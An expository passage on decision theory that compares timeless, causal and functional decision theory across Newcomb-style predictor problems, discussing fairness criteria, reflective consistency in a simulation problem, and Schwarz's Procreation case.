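Yudkowsky's two requirements for a decision-determined problem lead to conflicting conclusions about whether this is fair. The problem meets the first requirement, because the predictor never asks which theory the player follows and the rules mention nothing about the player except the act. But the second requires agents with the same disposition to have the same chances, and the right-hand column of the table shows that they don't. The argument for Gloria needs this second requirement.

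A defender of TDT will therefore call the problem unfair and say that the CDT agent had better options, as Rachel says about Irene. The defender can point out that in Newcomb's problem, two people who make the same choice have the same chances, whatever theory they follow, but here taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 to one player and $1,000 to the other.

Schwarz doubts that defenders have a neutral definition of fairness. A causal theorist can agree that the outcome of a fair problem should depend only on the agent's behaviour, but say that Newcomb's problem fails this test too, because its outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Calling Newcomb's problem fair assumes that the content of the box depends on the agent in the relevant way.

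TDT may not be reflectively consistent in the simulation problem. Suppose a TDT agent learns about the game in advance and can rewrite its own program. If the predictor simulates the original program from the moment it faces the boxes, the agent should rewrite itself to take both and collect $1,001,000. It would then prefer to follow a different theory, as a CDT agent does before Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent gets the same warning and the same chance to rewrite itself, rewriting would leave the million-dollar box empty, so the agent should keep its program.

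Schwarz's Procreation case has a similar structure. A man believes that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, because he would probably not exist if FDT recommended having no children. If he follows CDT, he can have the same FDT father, stay childless and be happy. A TDT agent would also stay childless if he held his own existence fixed, but would have children if he recomputed it for each option.

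Critics can design such problems for other theories too. Suppose a predictor simulates a TDT agent choosing one of ten boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of getting it. A CDT agent who works this out takes box 1 and gets the million.

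*Functional Decision Theory* considers a similar game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a certain FDT agent. It suggests comparing that agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a matching game aimed at CDT. In the two-box game, the matching version simulates a CDT agent, which takes both boxes. The opaque box is therefore empty and a CDT player gets $1,000, while a TDT player gets $1,000,000 in the version aimed at TDT. According to the paper, however, nobody has a general and principled way to find the matching game.
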